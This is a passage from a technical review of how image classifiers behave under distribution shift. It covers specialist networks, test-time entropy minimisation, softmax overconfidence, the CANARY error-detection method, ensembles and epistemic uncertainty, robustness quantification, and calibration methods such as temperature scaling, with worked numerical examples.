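$$\text{roughness} = \sum_{r,c} \Bigl( \bigl|a_{r,c} - a_{r+1,c}\bigr| + \bigl|a_{r,c} - a_{r,c+1}\bigr| \Bigr)$$

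Pixel noise makes neighbouring values differ sharply, so a network that keeps this sum low has to suppress the noise before it reaches later layers. Used alone, the penalty shows the usual trade-off. On ImageNet-100 it lowered the error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8% and reduced accuracy on fog, contrast and brightness.

To classify an image, the system averages the two networks' predictions. Suppose there are two classes, and the specialist suited to the corruption gives the right class 90% while the other gives it 30%. The average is 60%, so the system classifies the image correctly. If the unsuited network gives the right class only 5%, the average falls to 47.5% and the system gets it wrong. The combination therefore works only if the unsuited network is also less confident.

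On the full ImageNet-C, the pair had a mean corruption error of 47.9%, compared with 51.9% for two ordinary copies trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. Its clean error was also lower, at 22.7% against 24.0%. But those copies had not trained on the extra noise, blur and contrast. A fairer comparison comes from ImageNet-100:

| First network | Second network | Clean error | Error on corrupted images |
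|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | AugMix | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Noise, blur and contrast | Noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| Noise and blur | Contrast | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| Noise and blur, with the penalty | Contrast | 11.7% | 25.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the extra augmentations, which reduced error by 10.1 points even when both networks used all of them. Dividing them between two specialists reduced error by another 0.6 points, and adding the penalty reduced it by a further 2.5. Saikia and colleagues did not report results for the penalty in a pair without specialists, so its benefit may depend little on specialisation. The results in all three lower rows also look better than they should on this benchmark, because its corruptions include Gaussian noise and contrast.

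Traffic images with real fog, rain, snow and sandstorms are a better test. On these, the specialised pair had an error of 14.5%, compared with 16.2% for two ordinary copies. The gains were smaller on other kinds of shift, at 0.7 points on ImageNet-R and 1.5 on ObjectNet. Saikia and colleagues expected this, since neither specialist was trained for changes such as unusual poses.

They found that training on altered contrast improved accuracy on fog, frost and brightness without raising error on clean images. This qualifies the failure of fog noise in Yin and colleagues' experiments. A network can gain robustness to low-frequency corruptions if the training images change in a way that keeps their structure.

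### Adapting to the test images

All of these remedies have to anticipate the shift. A network can also be adjusted once it is in use, with the unlabelled images it receives. Many networks rescale their internal features using averages and variances from the training data. The mildest adjustment replaces these with values computed from the new images and changes no weights. In Saikia and colleagues' tests, this cut a standard network's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 62.2%, and their specialised pair's from 47.9% to 41.2%. Wiles and colleagues found that the same method gave limited improvements at best. The difference is plausible, because a corruption changes the features of every image in a similar way, whereas a misleading correlation between colour and shape need not change the features' averages at all.

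Entropy minimisation goes further by changing the network's parameters $\theta$ to make its predictions more certain. For a batch of $N$ test images with predicted probabilities $p_\theta(x_i)$, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\bigl(p_\theta(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $H$ is the predictive entropy and $\eta$ the step size. The idea is that a good classifier is usually certain, so uncertainty is a sign that the shift has moved images towards the boundary between classes.

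No label appears in this formula. With natural logarithms, the slope of the entropy with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\ln p_k + H)$$

A step therefore raises the logit of any class whose probability is above $e^{-H}$, and lowers the others. The road-camera classifier, with logits of 3 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for bus, gave "car" a confidence of 84.4%. The entropy is 0.524, so the threshold is 0.59 and only "car" is above it. If the steps act directly on the logits with $\eta = 1$, confidence rises to 89.6% after one step and to 96.7% after five. If the object is really a truck, the probability of the correct answer falls from 11.4% to 2.2% over those five steps.

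In practice the steps change parameters that all images share, so an error on one image can affect the others. Suppose a classifier has two classes and gives a car a score of +2 and a truck a score of −2, where a positive score means "car". Fog adds the same amount to both scores, and the only parameter that can change is a bias $b$, which is also added to both. With $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ for a score $s$, an entropy step changes the bias in proportion to

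$$\sum_i s_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

If the fog adds 1.5, the scores are 3.5 and −0.5, and both predictions are still right. The sum is $0.100 - 0.118 = -0.018$, so the bias falls. After many small steps, the method returns the scores to +2 and −2, their values without fog.

If the fog adds 2.5, the scores are 4.5 and 0.5, and the truck is classified as a car. Both terms are positive, so the bias rises and the classifier's confidence in the wrong label grows. The steps begin to do harm instead of repair when the fog adds about 1.6, while the truck is still on the right side of the boundary. If the fog adds 1.8, the scores are 3.8 and −0.2. Both predictions are right at first, but the steps raise the bias until the truck is classified as a car, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

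The entropy falls in all three cases, so it can't show whether the adaptation is working. A classifier that labels every image "car" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. Ignoring uncertain images would not remove the risk, because in the two-class example a prediction influences the bias most when its confidence is about 82%, which is high enough to pass many thresholds whether or not the prediction is right.

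## How a classifier becomes confident and wrong

The confidence of a softmax classifier reflects how far an input lies from the decision boundary, where the two most likely classes tie, and not how closely the input resembles the training data. If a shift moves inputs far across the boundary, the classifier gets them wrong with high confidence.

This follows from the last layer, which computes the logit of each class as a weighted sum of the network's features $h$ plus a constant, $z_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k$. The log-odds of class $a$ against class $b$ are then

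$$\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h + (b_a - b_b)$$

This is the signed distance from $h$ to the boundary between the two classes, multiplied by the length of $w_a - w_b$. With only two classes and log-odds $L$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|L|})$. It levels off quickly, reaching 99.3% at log-odds of 5 and 99.995% at 10. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes this saturation as a loss of information about how difficult an input is.

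*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that confidence can mislead, because a classifier can give a high softmax probability to an input unlike every class and a low one to a familiar input that lies between two classes.

### The two-feature classifier under noise

The earlier two-feature example shows how large the effect can be. Each feature is the label $y$ (+1 or −1) plus noise, with variance 1 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. Its weight in the log-odds is 2 divided by that variance, so the classifier trained on clean data computes

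$$L = 2x_1 + 8x_2$$

Its confidence is above 95% when $|L|$ is greater than $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. Take an input with $y = 1$ (the other case is symmetrical). On clean data, $L$ has a mean of $2 + 8 = 10$ and a variance of $4\times 1 + 64\times 0.25 = 20$, so its standard deviation is 4.47. The chances of a confident right answer and a confident wrong one are

$$P(L > 2.94) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{10-2.94}{4.47}\right) = 94.3\% \qquad P(L < -2.94) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-2.94-10}{4.47}\right) = 0.2\%$$

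Now add noise of variance 4 to $x_2$. The mean of $L$ is still 10, but its variance rises to $4\times 1 + 64\times 4.25 = 276$ and its standard deviation to 16.6:

$$P(L > 2.94) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{7.06}{16.6}\right) = 66.4\% \qquad P(L < -2.94) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-12.94}{16.6}\right) = 21.8\%$$

The classifier is still over 95% confident on $66.4 + 21.8 = 88.2\%$ of inputs, but $21.8/88.2$, or about a quarter, of those predictions are wrong.

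| | Clean data | Noise on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 72.6% |
| Average confidence | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Inputs with confidence over 95% | 94% | 88% |
| Error rate among those inputs | 0.2% | 25% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Confidence hardly drops, because the noise spreads inputs out in both directions rather than moving them towards the boundary. The weight of 8 on $x_2$ magnifies the spread. The average size of the log-odds rises from 10.0 to 15.6, and the share of inputs with over 99.99% confidence from 57% to 64%.

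Suppose an input with $y = 1$ has $x_1 = 1$ and, because of the noise, $x_2 = -3$. The log-odds are $2 - 24 = -22$, so the classifier is practically certain of the wrong class. In the training data for that wrong class, $x_2$ had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of −3 is four standard deviations from that mean, but in the formula it counts as stronger evidence for the class than −1 would.

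### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

One possible response is to flag inputs that look unlike the training examples of the predicted class. In the two-feature example, this detects noisy inputs but doesn't separate wrong predictions from right ones. Suppose the system flags every input outside the ellipse that contains 99% of the predicted class's clean inputs. Under the noise on $x_2$, it flags about 37% of the confident wrong predictions, but also about 37% of the confident right ones. Noise that moves $x_2$ from 1 to 3 leaves the prediction right, while noise that moves it from 1 to −3 makes the prediction wrong, but both put $x_2$ four standard deviations from the average of the predicted class.

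Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found a similar problem in real networks. They tested how well various scores separate right from wrong predictions on corrupted and unusual images. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Two standard measures of distance from the training data, Mahalanobis distance and distance to the nearest neighbours, scored 0.42 and 0.49, both worse than chance.

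*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticises such distances even for finding unfamiliar inputs. The distances measure whether an input produces unusual features in the network, not whether it came from the training distribution. A network that never learned to distinguish two kinds of image may give them the same features.

Shin and Kim nevertheless expected the features to contain something that confidence misses. In the two-feature example, moving from $(-1, -1)$, the centre of the negative class, to $(3, -2)$ leaves the log-odds at −10, although $x_1$ is now four standard deviations from its usual value. With more features there are more such directions. If $s$ is the confidence and $W$ the matrix of last-layer weights, the chain rule gives

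$$\nabla_h s = W^{\top}\nabla_z s$$

The gradient of confidence with respect to the features is a single vector. A small change in the features at right angles to it leaves confidence the same, to first order. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so there are 767 independent directions in which a small change has no first-order effect on confidence. These directions differ from one input to the next, and a larger change along them can still affect confidence.

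The number is less serious than it sounds, because any smooth score that reduces the features to one number has a single gradient and so ignores all but one direction. This includes the score that Shin and Kim propose instead. The ignored directions matter only if they help to identify errors. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the geometry alone can't settle whether they do, and use experiments to answer the question.

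Their method, CANARY, needs no retraining:

1. Take the features of all training images that the network classified correctly. Use principal component analysis to find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and remove them. For ViT-B/16 this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.

2. For a new image, find the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.

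3. Convert this distance to a rank $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert confidence to a rank $s_m$ in the same way, so that a high value of either rank suggests a correct prediction.

4. Combine the two, with a weight $w$ chosen on clean validation images:

$$S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

Suppose an image has higher confidence than 60% of the validation images but a more unusual residual than 99% of them. With ViT-B/16's weight of $w = 0.95$, it gets the same score as an image with a typical residual and higher confidence than 49% of the validation images. With EfficientNet-B4's weight of $w = 0.70$, the 49% drops to 11%.

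Shin and Kim tested five networks, each on the 75 versions of ImageNet-C and on two sets of natural images, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 of these 385 conditions, by a measure that averages error rates over all confidence thresholds and adjusts for the network's accuracy. By AUROC it did so in 379, and its largest loss was 0.0002. The average gains were small:

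| Network | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of CANARY | Weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.70 |

The gain means that out of 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong prediction, CANARY orders 8 more correctly for ViT-B/16 and 88 more for EfficientNet-B4. The largest gain, 0.028, was for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions. CANARY helped most for classifiers whose confidence ranked predictions worst on clean images, so a hospital or carmaker could estimate its benefit before using it.

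The count of 382 is good evidence that the method is safe to add, but it gives little indication of how much the method helps. A score that puts 95% of its weight on confidence can't do much worse than confidence alone. Removing the main directions also seems to matter less than the theory suggests. Keeping all of them changed the combined AUROC on Swin-B by less than 0.001, compared with a total gain of 0.008. *CORE* (2026) also separates the confidence signal from the feature directions at right angles to it, but does so to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than errors.

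Shin and Kim note that CANARY cannot detect an error if the shifted image looks typical of the wrong class. In the two-feature example, noise can move a positive input to $(1, -1)$. The classifier is then 99.8% confident that the input is negative, and $x_2$ equals its average for that class.

### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Two patients can have identical scans but different diseases, so no classifier could get both right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) defines it as the difference between the distribution a classifier has learned and the distribution of the test data. This difference can result from wrong modelling assumptions, too few training examples or a distribution shift.

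The two-feature classifier has an error rate of 27.4% when $x_2$ is noisy. The best possible weights for that noise would still give an error rate of 13.3%, which is due to aleatoric uncertainty. The other 14.1 points are epistemic, because they come from learning the weights on clean data. More training data usually reduces epistemic uncertainty, but more clean data would not reduce this error because the classifier would learn the same weights.

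A single softmax probability doesn't show why a network is uncertain. A confidence of 50% could mean that the classes overlap or that the training data had too few similar examples. Confidence does tend to be lower where there were fewer similar examples. *VOLTA* (2026) cites research from 2021 that attributes this to the near-optimal structure of networks' decision boundaries and to the way deep networks filter their inputs. But this is only a tendency, and several methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from limited training data, more directly.

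### Dropout, ensembles and Gaussian processes

These methods replace a single prediction with a range of plausible ones. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 ways of estimating uncertainty, including the three best-known of these methods.

Monte Carlo dropout uses one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's activations at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing so after training. It runs each input through the network several times, with different activations switched off each time, and averages the resulting probabilities.

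A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks, usually with the same architecture but different random seeds. Training five networks takes about five times as much compute as training one, whereas Monte Carlo dropout needs extra compute only when the network makes predictions.

A Gaussian-process head replaces the last layer with a distribution over functions that fit the training data. For each input, it gives every logit a mean and a variance, and the variance depends on how similar the input's features are to those of the training examples. The simplest case is a process that predicts a number and has one training example, $h_1$. Let $k$ be a similarity that equals 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise in the training value. The variance at $h$ is

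$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = 1 - \frac{k(h,h_1)^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the variance is 0.09 at the training example and rises to 1, its value before training, far from it. A classifier then averages the softmax over the possible logits, which lowers the confidence when the variance is high. For example, if the log-odds have a mean of 3, the average probability is 95% at a variance of 0.1 but about 73% at a variance of 20.

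This works only if unfamiliar images have unfamiliar features. One version, the spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), therefore restricts the earlier layers so that they roughly preserve the distances between inputs. A Gaussian-process head still has the same weakness as other distance measures. In the two-feature example, its variance would be much higher at $(1, -3)$ than at the centre of the negative class, but only moderately higher at $(1, -1)$.

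With several sets of probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and their average $\bar p$, researchers often split the predictive entropy into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty of the individual members. The epistemic part is zero when all members give the same probabilities, and grows as they disagree. Here are three cases with two members and two classes, in bits:

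| First member's probability of "car" | Second member's probability of "car" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the last row both estimates are low, and they are the same whether the object is a car or a truck. The epistemic part measures disagreement between members, so it can't detect a mistake that they all make.

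Distribution shift can easily cause such a mistake. Suppose an ensemble has three members trained on different samples of the two-feature data. They will have learned similar weights, say (1.8, 8.4), (2, 8) and (2.2, 7.6). When noise moves a positive input to $(1, -1)$, the members' log-odds are −6.6, −6.0 and −5.4. Each is at least 99.5% confident in the wrong class, and the epistemic part of the entropy is only 0.0004 bits. The noise has made $x_2$ nearly useless, but every member relies on it because it was the better feature in training.

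An ensemble is more informative when the training data don't determine which features a classifier uses. In the earlier example with identical features, one member could rely on $x_1$ and another on $x_2$, and noise on $x_2$ would make them disagree. But the members may not differ. Standard training on the collages of Teney and colleagues produced a classifier that relied only on the handwritten digit, and a classifier trained with a new seed might well do the same. Among the 50 ResNet-50s of D'Amour and colleagues, the seed likewise explained little of the damage from pixelation.

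### How the estimates perform

Mucsányi and colleagues found that the entropy split rarely separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice. When they applied it to 12 methods on ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

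The more elaborate methods were also little better than ordinary confidence at telling right predictions from wrong ones. On clean ImageNet images, most had an AUROC within 0.014 of a single standard network's. Two methods that train the network to output a distribution over probabilities did clearly better, but they made the classifier less accurate. They lost their advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues required the methods to have similar accuracy.

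Uncertainty estimates can specialise too. In a test of whether each method gave higher uncertainty to corrupted images than to clean ones, a version of Mahalanobis distance tuned on corruptions of the same severity did best. It lost its lead at the next severity level, and it was the only method that could not distinguish correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary images. A method that combines a similar distance with SNGP's restriction on the earlier layers was the worst at detecting corruption, with an AUROC of 0.675.

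Confident errors need not become more common relative to other errors under shift. As Mucsányi and colleagues increased the severity of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10-C, however, the AUROC fell along with accuracy, as it does in the two-feature example. They suggest that ImageNet's much more varied training images explain the difference, but they didn't test this, and the two experiments also used different architectures.

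### How far a model can change before its prediction flips

Robustness quantification calculates how wrong a model could be without changing a given prediction, rather than estimating how wrong the model is. Detavernier and De Bock introduced the term in 2025, building on earlier work with sets of probability distributions. They apply the method to generative classifiers, which learn the joint probability $p(c,f)$ of a class $c$ and features $f$, and choose the class that makes this probability highest.

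The simplest version replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of the learned distribution with any other distribution $q$:

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,q$$

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which some $q$ can change it. The most damaging $q$ gives all its probability to the second most likely class, $c_2$, together with the observed features. The top class, $c_1$, loses its lead when

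$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p(c_2,f) + \varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(c_1,f)$$

With $\Delta = p(c_1,f) - p(c_2,f)$, the solution is $\varepsilon = \Delta/(1+\Delta)$.

Unlike softmax confidence, robustness depends on how common the input is. Suppose one set of features makes up 10% of the data and the classifier is 80% confident, so $\Delta = 0.08 - 0.02 = 0.06$. Another set makes up 0.1% of the data and the classifier is 99% confident, so $\Delta = 0.00099 - 0.00001 = 0.00098$. The less confident prediction is far more robust (0.057 against 0.001), because a small error in the learned distribution could overturn the more confident one.

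A local version changes the individual parts of a model. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, multiplies the probability of a class by the probability of each feature value in that class. Suppose these numbers are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 for the top class, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the other. The joint probabilities are 0.24 and 0.03, so the confidence is 89%. If each part can change by a share $\varepsilon$, the prediction flips when

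$$(0.5+t)(0.2+t)(0.3+t) = 0.24,\qquad t = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The solution is $t = 0.3$, or $\varepsilon = 0.23$. If the first feature value is ten times rarer in both classes, at 0.08 and 0.02, the confidence is still 89%, but the robustness falls to 0.08.

Detavernier and De Bock first tested both versions on artificial data with three classes and four features. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25 to 100 examples and replaced up to 40% of the training distribution with a random one. As the shift grew and the training sets shrank, the robustness measures identified reliable predictions better than confidence, entropy or the ensemble estimates did.

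The results on 14 real datasets were less one-sided. Detavernier and De Bock removed the least reliable predictions step by step according to each measure, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining ones. Local robustness scored highest on 6 of the datasets. When they used only 50 training examples and corrupted each feature value in them with a probability of 20%, it scored highest on 9. The simpler global version was not competitive in either setting.

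Counting wins exaggerates the difference, because six uncertainty measures split the remaining datasets. Averaged over all 14 datasets, local robustness was about 1.0 points behind the total entropy of a ten-member ensemble in the normal setting and about 0.8 points ahead in the harder one. This supports the idea that robustness is more useful under shift, but the gain is modest, and the shift consisted of random errors in the training data rather than a change such as a new scanner.

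Robustness and uncertainty may work best together. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, ranked predictions by each measure and took a weighted average of the ranks. Combining robustness with entropy was usually the best option or a close second. But in later tests with generative forests, a probabilistic relative of random forests, the weights chosen on the training data were often 0 or 1, which discards one of the measures, while the best weights for the test data were usually in between.

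Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, tried two other ways of limiting how far the model can change. The differences on 11 datasets were small, and they decline to name a best measure. But with the forests, plain confidence was misleading even without a deliberate shift. The most confident 10% of predictions were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the most confident 90%. The most robust 10% were right about 90% of the time. The ensemble's epistemic estimate did slightly better, at 91.7%, but it required training extra forests on resampled data, which robustness does not.

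Most image classifiers are neural networks that give only the probability of each class for a given input, and not how likely the input itself is. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, derived a measure for such classifiers by limiting how much the ratio between any two probabilities can change. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest class probabilities, the robustness is

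$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1}$$

With many classes, $r$ can rank predictions differently from confidence. If the top class has 50% and five others have 10% each, $r$ is 0.8. If two classes have 60% and 40%, $r$ is 0.33, although the confidence is higher. When there are only two classes, the two rankings are always the same.

The new measure also loses the original's main advantage, because the probability of the input cancels out of the ratio and a rare input can be as robust as a common one. The two-feature classifier's wrong prediction at $(1, -3)$ has a robustness of almost exactly 1. Lassance and De Bock warn that their measure may favour overconfident predictions, and recommend calibrating the classifier first.

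## Calibration fitted on clean data and measured under shift

Calibration methods adjust a classifier's confidence to match its accuracy. Engineers can measure accuracy only on labelled data, which in practice usually means clean validation data. The adjustment stays the same when a shift later changes the accuracy.

### Temperature scaling

*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) describes temperature scaling as still the most widely used way to calibrate a classifier after training. It divides every logit by one constant, the temperature $T$:

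$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The road-camera classifier, with logits of 3 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for bus, has a confidence of 84.4%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of $T = 2$ gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and lowers the confidence to 62.9%. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence. Neither changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on $N$ validation examples:

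$$T^* = \arg\min_T\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_{y_i}(x_i;T)$$

In the two-feature example, the classifier's average confidence on clean data equals its accuracy, 98.7%, and the best temperature is exactly 1. When noise of variance 4 hits $x_2$, accuracy falls to 72.6% but average confidence only to 97.2%. The temperature is still 1, because nothing in the formula depends on the new data. No other temperature would improve the ranking either. With two classes, scaling keeps all inputs in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC stays at 0.69. (With more classes the order can change.)

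Real images can give much the same result. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clean satellite images left the ECE under cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400.

### Penalties on confident predictions

Two other common methods act during training. Label smoothing moves a small share $\lambda$ of the target probability from the correct class to all $C$ classes equally, so the label vector $y$ becomes

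$$\tilde y = (1-\lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

Entropy regularisation keeps the labels but subtracts a multiple of the predictive entropy from the loss, which rewards less certain predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_y - \alpha H(p)$$

Typical settings are $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. For an input with two possible classes and a label that is never in doubt, ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence approaches 100%, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. The loss is lowest at a confidence of 97.5% with label smoothing, 99.995% with entropy regularisation, and about 96.3% with both. These limits apply to the training inputs, and a shifted input further from the decision boundary can still get a higher confidence.

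### Corruptions of increasing severity

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google made calibration under shift a standard question with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They compared several methods on images, text, online advertisements and genetic sequences. For the main image tests, they applied 16 types of corruption at five severities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They fitted temperatures on clean validation data and built each ensemble from ten networks.

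Accuracy and calibration both worsened with every method as severity rose. Each cell of the table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE over the 80 corrupted versions of a test set.

| Method | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
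| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted images, but it helped less where calibration was worst. On ImageNet it cut the lower quartile of calibration error by 46% and the upper quartile by 21%, while the ensemble cut the upper quartile by 68%. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble's lower quartile was higher than temperature scaling's, so the ensemble did better there only on the harder corruptions.

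The Brier score also rose with severity, and the methods ranked similarly. Its upper quartile on CIFAR-10 was 0.747 for the standard network, 0.670 after temperature scaling and 0.572 for the ensemble. Some of the ensemble's gain comes from its higher accuracy. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shifts, so size alone doesn't explain the ensemble's results. Five members gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

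The advertising data are an exception to both patterns. The task was to predict whether a user would click on an ad, and Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by replacing a growing share of the category values with random ones. Temperature scaling made both measures worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391. The ensemble had the best median Brier score (0.366), but its ECE of 0.100 was no better than the standard network's.

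The ranking of the methods could also reverse under shift. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a distribution over the network's weights was the least accurate on ordinary images but had by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting this method to work on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

### Natural shifts in eight tasks

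Roschewitz and colleagues asked whether such findings hold for natural shifts. Four of their eight tasks are medical: mammograms from new scanners, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from other places and equipment, and tissue samples with different staining. Two others use photographs of unfamiliar subgroups of the training classes. Of the last two, one uses images from wildlife cameras in new locations, and the other uses drawings or clip art in place of photographs.

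They trained 420 classifiers with five different losses. Some started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data.

Among classifiers trained from scratch without further calibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On the two tasks with unfamiliar subgroups, the combination's ECE was 50% lower than that of ordinary cross-entropy. Neither penalty was as consistent alone. Once Roschewitz and colleagues calibrated the classifiers after training, the choice of loss made no consistent difference.

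The most effective calibration for a single classifier used images that had nothing to do with the task. It works as follows for temperature scaling:

1. Take the clean validation set and add photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as there are validation images.

2. Give each texture a label that divides the probability equally among all classes.

3. Fit $T$ on the combined set.

Including the textures raises the fitted temperature. Suppose the road-camera classifier gives a texture logits of 3, 1 and 0. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the cross-entropy on that texture from 1.84 to 1.30, but raises it from 0.17 to 0.46 on a real car with the same logits. The fitted temperature is a compromise between the two, so it makes the classifier less confident than a temperature fitted on clean data alone would.

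Calibrators fitted with textures did best under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score. The textures didn't have to resemble the images in the task, and they helped with both mammograms and ordinary photographs. That suggests the benefit comes mainly from lower confidence rather than from any information about the shift.

The same comparison weakens the case for more complicated methods. Energy-based calibration, which gives each input its own temperature, had earlier beaten simpler methods on corrupted images, but the simpler methods had not been given the unrelated images it used. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave every calibrator the same textures, they found no significant differences between the calibrators. Density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature by an input's distance from familiar examples, substantially improved calibration on mammograms but made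 some calibrators worse on the tissue samples. It had little effect on three other tasks.

Lower confidence can worsen calibration when the data have not shifted. On five of the eight tasks, the methods that were better calibrated under shift tended to be worse calibrated on clean data, sometimes much worse in the case of calibrators fitted with textures. A hospital that sees mostly familiar scans might therefore be better off without those calibrators.

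Starting from a foundation model improved calibration on both clean and shifted data. A separate test indicated that the improvement came from pretraining rather than network size. Calibration was still necessary after pretraining, since adding textures continued to help. Temperature scaling with textures gave the best average of clean and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

The advice about textures reverses for ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three classifiers were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever calibration method was used. But fitting the calibrators with textures often worsened an ensemble's calibration on shifted data, including the mammograms, retinal photographs and tissue samples, and worsened it even more on clean data.

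A likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence. If three members give a class 90%, 90% and 30%, the ensemble gives it 70%. Such disagreement tends to increase under shift, so a further reduction can make the ensemble underconfident. This would also explain why calibrating each member before averaging gave better results under shift, while calibrating the finished ensemble gave better results on clean data for most tasks. Calibrating the finished ensemble corrects any underconfidence that averaging causes on clean data, but the correction also raises confidence under shift.

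### Networks that start out underconfident

Whether a shift makes a classifier overconfident depends on its calibration on clean data, but all these remedies assume that it does. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported in 2021 that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less under shift than that of older ones. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three later networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and found them underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs.

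Calibration on clean images had worsened as accuracy improved. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. The newer networks did better under shift. Their ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNetV2 than on clean images, while the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. The newer networks' ECE also fell as the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe.

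Part of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. Suppose a network is 86% accurate on clean images with an average confidence of 77%. If a shift lowers accuracy to 70% and confidence to 71%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 1. Calibrating on clean images corrects the original underconfidence with a temperature below 1. This raises average confidence on clean images to 86%, but it also raises confidence on the shifted images, where it was already about right.

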